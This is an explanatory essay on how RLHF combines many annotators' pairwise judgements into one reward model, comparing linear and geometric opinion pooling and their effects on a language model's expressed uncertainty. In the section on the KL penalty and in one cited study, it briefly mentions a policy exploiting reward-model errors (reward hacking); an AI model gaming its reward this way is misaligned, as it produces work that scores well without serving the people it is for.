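# How aggregating many annotators into one reward model shapes a model's expressed uncertainty

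## Annotators, reward models and what counts as a model's uncertainty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. A developer shows many people pairs of model replies, asks which reply is better, and uses the answers to steer the model towards the replies people choose. People often disagree, but the usual method combines their judgements into a single score for each reply. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied a closely related problem called opinion pooling, which is how to combine several people's probability distributions into one. The functions that do this, called pooling rules, differ in how much of the group's uncertainty they preserve. The theory can therefore help to answer whether combining many people's judgements into one score makes a language model more certain than the people who trained it.

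### From choices to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the pipeline in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people, called annotators, to compare replies, and use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that score well. At this stage the language model is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the replies it could give to a prompt.

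RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining on internet text. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward correct answers directly, because a program can check them. The choices of annotators (or of an AI judge standing in for them) matter more for contested political and moral questions, where no program can check the answer.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If reply A has score r(A) and reply B has score r(B), then

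P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all the comparisons. Only differences between scores matter here, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their own *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

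This step usually discards how strongly an annotator preferred a reply and who the annotator was. Many annotation forms let people mark a reply as "slightly" or "much" better, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only the direction of the preference. The loss also doesn't include the annotator's identity. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that influences a choice without reaching the reward model "hidden context", and the annotator's identity is their main example.

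In the last step the policy π learns to maximise

(average reward of π's replies) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this step, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty, a policy trained only to maximise its score would exploit its errors. β sets the strength of the penalty, and when it is small, the reward dominates. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but its standard form keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and the reference model.

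### Two annotators and three replies

Suppose the prompt is "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?" and there are three candidate replies. Left to choose among all three, two annotators would pick them with these probabilities:

| | "yes" | "it depends" | "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Annotators normally see two replies at a time, so we need a rule to connect these numbers to pairwise choices. The simplest is the Luce choice rule, a hypothesis from mathematical psychology that the odds of choosing A over B equal the ratio of their probabilities, whatever other replies are available.

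P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Annotator 1 picks "yes" over "it depends" with probability 0.79/0.99, or about 80%. They pick "yes" over "no" with probability 0.79/0.80, or nearly 99%, and "it depends" over "no" with probability 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. Annotator 2 has the same probabilities with "yes" and "no" swapped.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the logarithm of the probability as the score. If the score for "it depends" is set to zero, annotator 1's scores are 1.37 for "yes" and −3.00 for "no". *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best-fitting scores recover a single annotator's whole distribution, with e^r(A) proportional to p(A), if the annotator follows the Luce rule, every pair has some chance of coming up, and data are unlimited. In a simulation with 32,768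 comparisons drawn from a distribution with two separate peaks, a small neural network found both peaks. A single score per reply can therefore represent one person's divided opinion. However, the theorem assumes that all the choices come from one distribution, and annotators 1 and 2 have different distributions.

The Luce rule is an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. Each long text has a tiny probability because there are so many possible long texts, so the rule, taken literally, favours short ones. When Dumoulin and colleagues built an artificial annotator from a language model trained only on long sentences, the rule made it prefer short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time. Replies as short as the three above mostly avoid this problem.

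### What a choice can reflect

The table does not specify what annotator 1's 0.79 is a probability of. Annotator 1 may believe, based on the evidence, that higher minimum wages reduce employment. The choice may instead express a value, such as a dislike of wage regulation, or a taste, such as a preference for plain answers over hedged ones. The annotator may also have misread the question, or had no view and had to click something.

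An annotator's choice between two replies can leave the reason for it unclear. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on replies from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second reply, which is more accurate, longer and more cautious than the first. The label is equally consistent with a preference for any of these qualities.

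What an annotator's click means affects how it should be combined with others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who supply evidence about some fact, and those who have authority, as representatives of a population, over what the system should do. If annotators 1 and 2 are witnesses to a fact about labour markets, at least one of them leans towards the wrong answer, and a majority vote among many witnesses may well be correct. If they are representatives, neither is mistaken, and the majority view needs some other justification for prevailing. The wording of the question can push annotators towards one role. Asking "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" treats them as witnesses, whereas asking which reply they prefer leaves their role largely unclear.

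Slips are the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can ask the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called a reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and since the form also offered "about the same", some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other reply. Still, the running example looks fairly realistic, since someone who picks "yes" over "it depends" 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also match their own earlier choice about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

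Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one PRISM annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference. Because all 44 cases were conspicuous inconsistencies, we can infer little from that share about how common such inconsistencies are among all judgements. They also dispute the assumption that annotators' errors cancel out. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Part of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

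Asking annotators the same question again does not separate their beliefs from their values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both would pass a repeat test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste although they were answering different questions. Reading behaviour offers another clue. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), long and looping reading paths were associated with disagreement between annotators, and re-reading with agreement. Such correlations are useful across a dataset but don't show why a particular person chose "yes".

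### Disagreement and estimation uncertainty

A reward model can be uncertain which of two replies people will prefer because it was trained on too few comparisons of the relevant kind, or because the annotators disagree. The first is estimation uncertainty, which more data reduces. Disagreement is a difference between annotators that would remain however much data anyone collected. For example, a million more comparisons from annotators 1 and 2 would make the estimates of their probabilities very precise, but wouldn't change the difference between those probabilities.

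One way to estimate the first kind is to train several reward models on the same task and see how far their predictions spread. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, sets out the standard decomposition. If Y is the outcome of a comparison (1 or 0) and θ stands for the reward model's parameters, then

Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]).

The first term is estimation uncertainty, and the second is the randomness that would remain if the parameters were known. If every reward model in a set predicts a 50% chance that "yes" beats "no", the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is estimation uncertainty. Collecting more labels is worthwhile only in the second case.

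The leftover term covers more than disagreement, though. Two equally large camps that always choose opposite replies produce an even split, but so do annotators who are all torn or all clicking at random. The Bradley-Terry model treats these populations alike. *RewardUQ* makes explicit the assumption that each reply has one fixed true reward and that all remaining variation is random noise in the label, so a lasting conflict between people counts as noise.

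Separating uncertainty due to limited data from disagreement among annotators requires several people's annotations of the same item. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the spread across an ensemble to measure the first and the variance among those annotations to measure the second. That variance also includes annotators' slips, which can't be separated from disagreement unless some of the same people judge the item twice.

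### Three ways a model can express uncertainty

The uncertainty discussed so far belongs to annotators or to the reward model. Users interact only with the policy, which can express uncertainty in at least three ways. Each can occur without the others, as the minimum-wage question illustrates.

A model that answers a question with "Yes, it does" in half of its conversations and "No, it doesn't" in the other half has a wide answer spread, meaning that its probability is distributed over different replies to the same prompt. If it always answers without hedging, someone who asks only once can't tell that the spread is wide. A common measure of spread is entropy, which for three replies ranges from 0 bits, when one reply has all the probability, to 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely. Each annotator in the running example has an entropy of about 0.80 bits.

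A second model always replies, "Yes, and I am about 60% sure." Its answer spread is zero, and the doubt appears only in its stated confidence, which is how sure it says it is, in words or numbers. The reply doesn't mention what anyone else thinks.

A third model always replies, "Economists disagree about this, but the answer is no." It reports disagreement, but its answers have no spread and it expresses no doubt about them. The report is a factual claim about economists, which a model could make with great confidence whether or not it is true.

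The reply "it depends" can be a confident claim that the effect varies with the size of the increase and the state of the local labour market, so it doesn't fit any of these descriptions by itself. A policy that always replies "it depends" has no answer spread, while one that splits its probability between "yes" and "no" has a lot. A reader who sees only one reply from each would probably call the first policy more uncertain.

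Expressed confidence is appropriate when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches accuracy. About 70% of the claims to which a model assigns 70% confidence should be true. Calibration is different from caution. If half the statements in a list are true, a model that gives every statement 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by their stated probability, compare the average probability in each bin with the actual frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

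The same calculation applies to reward models, but the frequency is how often people choose a reply. If 70% of annotators prefer "yes" to "no" as the answer to a question about how the minimum wage affects employment, a reward model that predicts 70% is calibrated, whatever the true effect is. A language model that used 70% as its confidence in "yes" would be treating the share of annotators who prefer that answer as the probability that it is true.

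## Linear pooling: averaging the probabilities

The simplest pooling rule is the average. If n people give an event A the probabilities P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A), linear pooling gives the group

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights are fixed numbers, none of them negative, that sum to one. With equal weights, annotators 1 and 2 produce the pool (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) for "yes", "it depends" and "no". A lottery that picks one of the two annotators at random and lets that person choose the reply has the same distribution.

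The usual reference for the rule is a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, though Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, suggest it may go back to Laplace. In 1974 Morris DeGroot used repeated averaging to model how a group reaches consensus. At each step, every member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. Under mild conditions on the weights, all the opinions converge to the same linear pool of the original ones.

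Weights can reflect competence. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. Equal weights give 50%. If the third works on other diseases and gets half as much weight as each of the others, the pool falls to 46%. The literature calls a pool that gives one person all the weight a dictatorship.

### Why two requirements leave only averages

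Theorists usually start with requirements for combining distributions and ask which rules meet them. Eventwise independence requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires the group to adopt any distribution that all its members share. János Aczél and Carl Wagner (1980) and Kevin McConway (1981) proved that when there are more than two mutually exclusive outcomes, only linear pooling meets both requirements for every combination of opinions.

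The idea of the proof is short. Under eventwise independence, each event has its own function f, which turns the list of members' probabilities for that event into the group's probability. Let x be the list of probabilities for "yes" and y the list for "no". The list for the combined event "yes or no" is x + y, and the group's probabilities have to add up as well, so

f_yes-or-no(x + y) = f_yes(x) + f_no(y).

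By unanimity, the group gives probability zero to any event that everyone gives probability zero. Setting y to zero therefore shows that f_yes-or-no is the same function as f_yes, and setting x to zero shows that it is the same as f_no. So all events share one function f, and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The only functions that satisfy this equation and never go negative are weighted sums. The weights must sum to one because, by unanimity, the group gives probability one to any event that everyone gives probability one.

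The third reply matters because it lets x and y vary separately. With only "yes" and "no", y is always 1 − x, and many other rules also work. For example, three people could take the median of their probabilities for each reply, and the two medians would always sum to one. With three replies, the medians may not sum to one. If three people each give 0.8 to a different reply and 0.1 to the other two, every median is 0.1, and the total is 0.3.

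The theorem also rules out giving each person more weight on the subjects they know best. If the pool uses only annotator 1's probability for "yes" and only annotator 2's for "no", both replies get 0.79, and the probabilities sum to 1.58 instead of 1.

How much the theorem supports averaging depends on its two requirements. Eventwise independence is practical because a committee can settle one event at a time, and whoever sets the agenda can't change the group's opinion about snow by adding hail to the list. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, express this as a consistency condition that merging outcomes before pooling should give the same answer as merging them afterward. If we merge "yes" and "no" into "a definite answer", each annotator gives it a probability of 0.80, and the pooled probability is also 0.80 in either order.

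The requirement is less attractive for artificial combinations of events. Dietrich and List see no reason why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on members' probabilities for that combination, when their separate opinions about snow and about wind are available. Averaging also creates correlations that no member believes exist. In Pennock and Wellman's example, two people both treat two events as independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The averages are 0.65 and 0.55, so if the events were independent, the probability of both happening would be 0.3575. Averaging the two people's probabilities for both happening gives 0.365 instead.

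Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, does not count this against the rule, because a correlation in someone's probabilities need not mean they think the events are connected. For example, a coin might land heads either 10% or 90% of the time, with each bias equally likely. The tosses don't affect one another, yet after one head the probability of a second rises from 50% to 82%, because the first head is evidence about the bias.

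Preserving unanimity can be the wrong requirement when people have separate evidence, though it looks harder to reject. Suppose two annotators start at 50% on a claim, and each finds independent evidence that moves them to 90%. Each body of evidence favours the claim by nine to one, so together they favour it by 81 to one, and someone who knew both would be almost 99% sure. The linear pool stays at 90%. If the annotators are witnesses to a fact, in Coyne's distinction between annotators' roles, averaging has lost evidence. If they are representatives whose preferences should count, there is no reason to move the group from the 90% they agree on.

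### How the average keeps disagreement

A linear pool is never less uncertain, by the usual measures, than its members are on average. For entropy the relation is exact:

entropy of the pool = Σ wᵢ × entropy of Pᵢ + Σ wᵢ × KL(Pᵢ ‖ pool).

The formula follows from the lottery. The pool's entropy is the average of −log(pool's probability) over replies drawn from the pool. For replies that come from member i, this average equals the member's entropy plus its divergence from the pool. Divergences are never negative, and they are all zero only when every member with positive weight has the same distribution, so any disagreement among those members adds to the pool's entropy.

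In the running example, pooling raises the entropy from 0.80 bits to 1.52. The extra 0.72 bits come from disagreement between the annotators, and they measure how much one learns, on average, from a single reply about which annotator gave it. If the two annotators never chose the same reply, the increase would be a full bit.

The pool keeps the amount of uncertainty but not its source. Two annotators who each held the distribution (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) would produce the same pool, with 1.52 bits of personal indecision and no disagreement.

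Averaging also protects minorities. The pool's probability for a reply can never fall below wᵢPᵢ, any one annotator's weight times their probability for it, so a person with a tenth of the weight who is certain of a reply guarantees it at least 10%. In the example, annotator 1 alone guarantees "yes" at least 0.395. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fact, that the linear pool is the distribution with the smallest average divergence from the members to it. This divergence becomes very large if the pool gives almost no probability to a reply that some member often chooses, so minimising it means giving some probability to every member's favourites. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018) shows that the same average also minimises squared distance.

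For numerical quantities, variance splits as entropy does. The pool's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two people's opinions about a quantity are normal distributions with means 0 and 6, each with variance 1, their equal-weight pool has mean 3 and variance 1 + 9 = 10. The pool has two peaks, very near 0 and 6, and its density at 3 is only about a forty-fifth of its density at the peaks. Someone told only the mean and variance might picture a single broad peak at 3, a value that both people consider very unlikely.

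### When the pool is too unsure

Preserving disagreement can be a flaw when the members are estimating a fact. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is itself uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities stay too far from 0 and 1.

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. Suppose a claim is true half the time, and two forecasters each receive an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each says 80% when their clue favours the claim and 20% when it doesn't, so each is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%. But both clues favour a true claim with probability 0.64 and a false one with probability 0.04, so the claim is true in 0.64/0.68, or 94%, of these cases.

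The general argument takes only a few lines. Let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 otherwise, let p and q be two calibrated forecasts, and let m be their average. Calibration implies that E[Yp] = E[p²] and E[Yq] = E[q²]. Averaging these gives

E[Ym] = E[m²] + ¼E[(p − q)²].

If the average m were calibrated, E[Ym] would equal E[m²], which is possible only if the two forecasts never differ. When they do differ, E[Ym] is larger than E[m²], so high values of m tend to be too low and low values too high.

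Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, measured the corresponding error for numerical forecasts. Averaging point forecasts cancels some of their errors, so the squared error of the average is lower than the members' average squared error by exactly their disagreement, defined as the variance of their means. But the linear pool's variance is higher than the members' average variance by that same amount. If each member's variance is right on average, the pool's is therefore too large by twice the expected disagreement. In one version of their example, the outcome is the sum of three independent quantities, each with variance 1, and two forecasters each see a different one. Each correctly states a variance of 2. The average of their forecasts has an expected squared error of 1.5, but the pool's average variance is 2.5.

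The result assumes that each member's own uncertainty is about right. Knüppel and Krüger point out that if members are overconfident, the variance added by their disagreement can improve the pool. Even a pool that is too unsure can be more accurate than its members. In the example with two clues, the expected squared error is 0.160 for each forecaster, 0.131 for their average, and 0.118 for a forecast that uses both clues fully.

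One solution is to correct the average afterwards. Ranjan and Gneiting pass the pooled probability through an adjustable curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. In *Combining predictive distributions* (2013), Gneiting and Ranjan extended the approach to forecasts of whole distributions and tried it on stock returns and Seattle temperatures. A simpler correction, extremising, pushes probabilities away from 50%, for example by squaring the odds. In the two-clue case, this turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, giving the correct probability of 94%. But if both forecasters had seen the same clue, 80% would already have been right and extremising would have made the pool overconfident. The size of the correction depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and estimating it usually requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

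Knüppel and Krüger propose a different remedy, the centred linear pool, which moves every member's distribution to the common mean before averaging. This removes the disagreement term and halves the bias, and it beat the ordinary linear pool in their simulations and on inflation data. It would summarise a conflict of values poorly, though, because for the two people with means 0 and 6 it gives a single narrow peak at 3.

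The linear pool (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) still describes the annotators accurately. A randomly chosen annotator would pick "yes" 40% of the time, so the pool is exactly calibrated as a forecast of that choice. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem doesn't apply here, because annotator 1's 0.79 describes that person's own choices and isn't a forecast of anyone else's. But as a probability that minimum wages cost jobs, the same 0.40 may imply much more doubt than the annotators' combined evidence supports.

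### Removing an option before or after averaging

Linear pooling also gives different results depending on whether the group learns something before or after the averaging. Albert Madansky analysed this failure in 1964, and Norman Dalkey took it up in 1975. Suppose the group learns that "no" is ruled out in the running example, leaving only "yes" and "it depends". Each distribution then has to be rescaled so that those two probabilities sum to one.

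| | "yes" | "it depends" |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, restricted | 0.798 | 0.202 |
| Annotator 2, restricted | 0.048 | 0.952 |
| Restrict first, then average | 0.423 | 0.577 |
| Average first, then restrict | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Averaging first makes "yes" twice as probable as "it depends", while restricting first makes "it depends" the most probable option. Madansky's theorem shows that for two people, the two orders give the same result only if one person has all the weight, if both gave the same total probability to the options that remain, or if their restricted opinions are the same. The requirement that the order never matter is called external Bayesianity, and geometric pooling satisfies it.

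The difference comes from the weights. Annotator 1 gave the two surviving replies a combined probability of 0.99, while annotator 2 gave them only 0.21. Restricting the pool after averaging effectively changes annotator 1's weight to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.21), or 82.5%, and annotator 2's to 17.5%. Averaging the restricted opinions with these new weights gives 0.667 again. Howard Raiffa proved in 1968 that, in general, the two procedures match if each person's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave to what the group later learned.

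Pettigrew argues that weights should change this way because people who expected the evidence have proved more reliable. Julia Staffel objects that the changes can be far too large. Two pollsters with equally good long records would start with equal weights, but if one gave an event an 80% chance, the other gave it 20%, and it happened, their weights would become 0.8 and 0.2. Pettigrew answers that the next surprise can reverse the shift, and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning makes equally large jumps. Suppose someone knows that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and has seen 500 heads and 500 tails. One more head should raise their confidence in the 80% bias from 50% to 80%. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the coin's bias must be one of two known values, while a pollster's long record is itself evidence about how much to trust them.

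Whether annotator 2 should lose influence depends on why "no" disappeared. If a decisive study had refuted it, annotator 2 would have made a bad prediction and might deserve less weight. But if the form showed only the other two replies, annotator 2 has made no mistake, and cutting their influence from a half to about a sixth would penalise them for preferring a reply the form didn't offer. Pairwise choices reflect opinions already restricted to the two replies shown, so if both annotators judge this pair equally often, 42.3% of their choices favour "yes", not 66.7%.

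### A fair summary or a best estimate

Dietrich and List distinguish two ways to justify a pooling rule. A procedural justification shows that the group's opinion fairly represents the members' opinions, and an epistemic one shows that it reflects their evidence or tracks the truth. They conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification but not an epistemic one, even if competent members get extra weight. The failures above support their view, because the result depends on when members update on shared evidence, and the pool doesn't accumulate evidence they hold separately.

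Pettigrew defends linear pooling on grounds of accuracy. The argument scores probabilities against the truth using a measure, such as squared error, under which people always expect their own probability to score best. It also assumes that a group can't hold an opinion if every member expects the same alternative to be more accurate. A theorem then shows that for any group opinion that isn't a linear pool of the members' opinions, there is a linear pool that every member expects to be more accurate. No linear pool has an alternative that all the members consider at least as good.

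With squared error, the theorem has a simple geometric explanation. Each member expects a candidate to be less accurate the further it lies from that member's own distribution, and any point outside the region of possible averages can be moved closer to all the members at once. Suppose someone proposed (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) as the joint opinion of annotators 1 and 2. Its squared distance from each annotator, summed over the three replies, is 0.44. The squared distance for the average, (0.40, 0.20, 0.40), is 0.30, so both annotators would expect the average to be more accurate.

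This argument does rest on accuracy, but it measures accuracy by what members expect before they learn from one another. In the two-clue case, both forecasters say 80%, so both expect a group probability of 80% to be more accurate than one of 94%, and the principle about groups rules out the better answer. Pettigrew accepts a limit of this kind. He wants to summarise the members' opinions, not the knowledge spread among them. He imagines two historians who have each found one of a pair of documents that would together prove a theory. Neither knows of the other's discovery, so both think the theory unlikely. A summary of their opinions should therefore give the theory a low probability, even though together they have the proof. Understood this way, his defence is compatible with much of what Dietrich and List say.

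The argument also doesn't determine the weights. A pool that gives annotator 1 all the weight is still linear, and annotator 1 expects no alternative to be more accurate. Equal weights therefore need a separate justification, such as fairness between the people represented.

Kinney (2022), in *Why Average When You Can Stack?*, argues that if accuracy is all that matters, a group should, where possible, combine the statistical models behind its members' probabilities instead of averaging the probabilities. For annotators 1 and 2, that would mean finding out how each reasons about wages and employment, but a record of their choices does not contain that reasoning.

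## Geometric pooling: averaging the log probabilities

Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of people's probabilities and then rescales the result to sum to one. With fixed weights that sum to one, the group's probability for an outcome x is

P(x) = P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ / Z,

where Z is the total of the numerator over all the outcomes. For two people with equal weights, this means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling.

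In the running example, the geometric mean of 0.79 and 0.01 is 0.089, which applies to both the first and third answers, and the geometric mean of 0.20 and 0.20 is 0.20. The three means add up to 0.378, and dividing by that total gives (0.235, 0.529, 0.235). "It depends" now has more than half the probability, although neither annotator ranks it first and each gives it only 20%.

The reason is easier to see in logarithms. With the score for "it depends" set to zero, "yes" scores 1.37 with annotator 1 and −3.00 with annotator 2, so its average is −0.81. "No" has the same average. Lowering a reply's probability from 20% to 1% moves its score more than twice as far as raising it from 20% to 79%, so a reply that both annotators find tolerable scores higher on average than one they disagree about. Under the Luce rule, these scores are also the Bradley-Terry scores, so averaging annotators' rewards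 amounts to geometric pooling.

### Updating before or after pooling

Geometric pooling satisfies external Bayesianity, the requirement that linear pooling failed when "no" dropped out of the running example. Dietrich and List give a short proof. Evidence multiplies the probability of each outcome x by a likelihood L(x), which is how probable the evidence would be if x were true, and rescaling then restores the total to one. If everyone updates before pooling, the pool is proportional to

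(P₁L)^w₁ × … × (PₙL)^wₙ = P₁^w₁ × … × Pₙ^wₙ × L^(w₁ + … + wₙ).

The weights sum to one, so the last factor is L, and the right-hand side is the original pool updated once on the same evidence. When "no" is ruled out, pooling before or after the update gives 0.308 for "yes" and 0.692 for "it depends".

Without this property, someone who controls when news comes out could steer the group's opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew are less sure that a group should want the property, because geometric pooling keeps the members' weights the same even when the evidence confirms one member's expectations and not another's.

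Geometric pooling gains external Bayesianity but gives up eventwise independence. Z depends on every outcome, so the pool's probability for one reply changes with what the annotators think of the others. Both annotators give "it depends" 20%. If we merge "yes" and "no" into "a definite answer" before pooling, the pool also gives "it depends" 20%. If we pool all three replies first, it gets 53%. Elkin and Pettigrew have a milder example, in which two people are both 50% sure that it will stay dry but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Their geometric pool over the three kinds of weather makes a dry day slightly more than 50% likely.

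For a yes-or-no event, geometric pooling is the same as averaging log odds, which forecasters often do one event at a time. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong post, shows how this can go wrong. Three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging log odds gives every event 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. Rescaling raises each event to one third, but then each event's probability has risen only because someone also asked about the other two.

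The list of options matters for language models too, because people can word the same answer in many ways. If two annotators both favour "no" but prefer different wordings of it, a geometric pool over the separate wordings treats them as partly disagreeing, which lowers the total probability of "no".

### Two directions of divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence isn't symmetric. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, so it is large when P often produces outcomes that Q makes very improbable. The linear pool minimises the average divergence from the members to the pool, while the geometric pool, as Razafindralambo and colleagues point out, minimises it in the other direction, from the pool to the members. For any candidate distribution Q,

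Σ wᵢ KL(Q ‖ Pᵢ) = KL(Q ‖ geometric pool) − log Z,

and the first term on the right is zero only when Q is the geometric pool itself.

A geometric pool must therefore avoid every reply that some member almost never gives, even if it is another member's favourite. In the running example, each pool does better on its own measure, here in bits:

| | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence from annotators to pool | 0.72 | 1.05 |
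| Average divergence from pool to annotators | 1.74 | 1.40 |

The quantity −log Z measures how much the annotators conflict. It is 1.40 bits here and would be zero if they agreed completely. Rescaling removes it from the pool.

Geometric pooling is also useful in forecasting, where a forecast is commonly scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Since log P(x) equals the members' average log probability minus log Z, the geometric pool beats its members' average score by the same 1.40 bits whichever reply turns out to be right. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that the linear pool never scores below its members' average either. They studied a family of averages that runs from the smallest of the members' probabilities to the largest, and only those from the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean have this guarantee.

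### Does geometric pooling destroy uncertainty?

Geometric pools have a reputation for being more concentrated than linear ones. Normal distributions fit that reputation perfectly. For the two people whose opinions have means 0 and 6 and variance 1, averaging the log densities gives

−[x² + (x − 6)²]/4 = −(x − 3)²/2 − 4.5.

This is the logarithm of a normal curve with mean 3 and variance 1, apart from a constant. The distance between the two people's means affects only the constant, which rescaling removes. If their means were 0 and 600, the pool would have mean 300 and still have variance 1. The geometric pool therefore concentrates its probability around a value that neither person expects, whereas the linear pool kept both people's peaks.

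For a yes-or-no event, the geometric pool is also more confident than the linear pool when everyone is on the same side of 50%. If two people give 90% and 60%, the geometric pool is 78.6% and the linear pool is 75%. As probabilities rise above 50%, equal steps in probability correspond to increasingly large steps in log odds, so the more confident person has more influence on the geometric pool.

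If the members are on both sides of 50%, the order can reverse. Suppose three people give an event 90% and a fourth gives it 1 chance in 730. The first three people's odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 729 to 1, which cancels the fourth person's odds of 1 to 729. The geometric pool is therefore 50%, while the linear pool is 67.5%.

The geometric pool can also have higher entropy than the linear pool with equal weights and only two people, once there are three outcomes. The distributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.92 bits each. Their linear pool is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), with 1.37 bits, and their geometric pool is about (0.425, 0.425, 0.150), with 1.46 bits. Geometric pooling makes the third outcome 50% more probable than either person does.

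The same mechanism produces all these results. When every member gives an outcome the same probability, pooling multiplies that probability by 1/Z, because rescaling moves some of the probability lost by the disputed outcomes to it. This makes the distribution more even and tends to raise the entropy if the outcome was unlikely, but makes the distribution more concentrated if the outcome was already a strong candidate. In the running example, the factor of 2.65 raises "it depends" from 20% to 53%. The pool has 1.47 bits of entropy, slightly less than the linear pool's 1.52 and far more than each annotator's 0.80.

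Geometric pooling therefore does not always destroy uncertainty. In this example, it keeps nearly all of the spread across answers but moves much of the probability to a reply that neither annotator ranks first.

### The veto

The result is very sensitive to the smallest probabilities. Suppose both annotators keep "it depends" at 20%, but each shifts probability from the other's favourite to their own.

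| Probability each gives the other's favourite | "It depends", linear pool | "It depends", geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In the last row, each annotator gives the other's favourite outcome zero probability. A single zero removes an outcome from the pool, whatever probability everyone else gives it. If every outcome gets a zero from someone, the formula divides by zero and the pool is undefined, so Dietrich and List restrict the rule to people who give every outcome a probability above zero.

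Whether a veto is a flaw depends on why the annotator gave the low probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and sees nothing, so gives it 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Another expert does the same with the second bed. The linear pool gives the third bed about 50%, while the geometric pool gives it 94.6%, which is much closer to what someone who had heard both reports would believe. The answer "it depends" is in the same position as the third bed. If annotators 1 and 2 had each found strong evidence against a different one of the definite answers, "it depends" would deserve to lead. If they merely disliked those answers, its lead would only reflect a compromise between their preferences.

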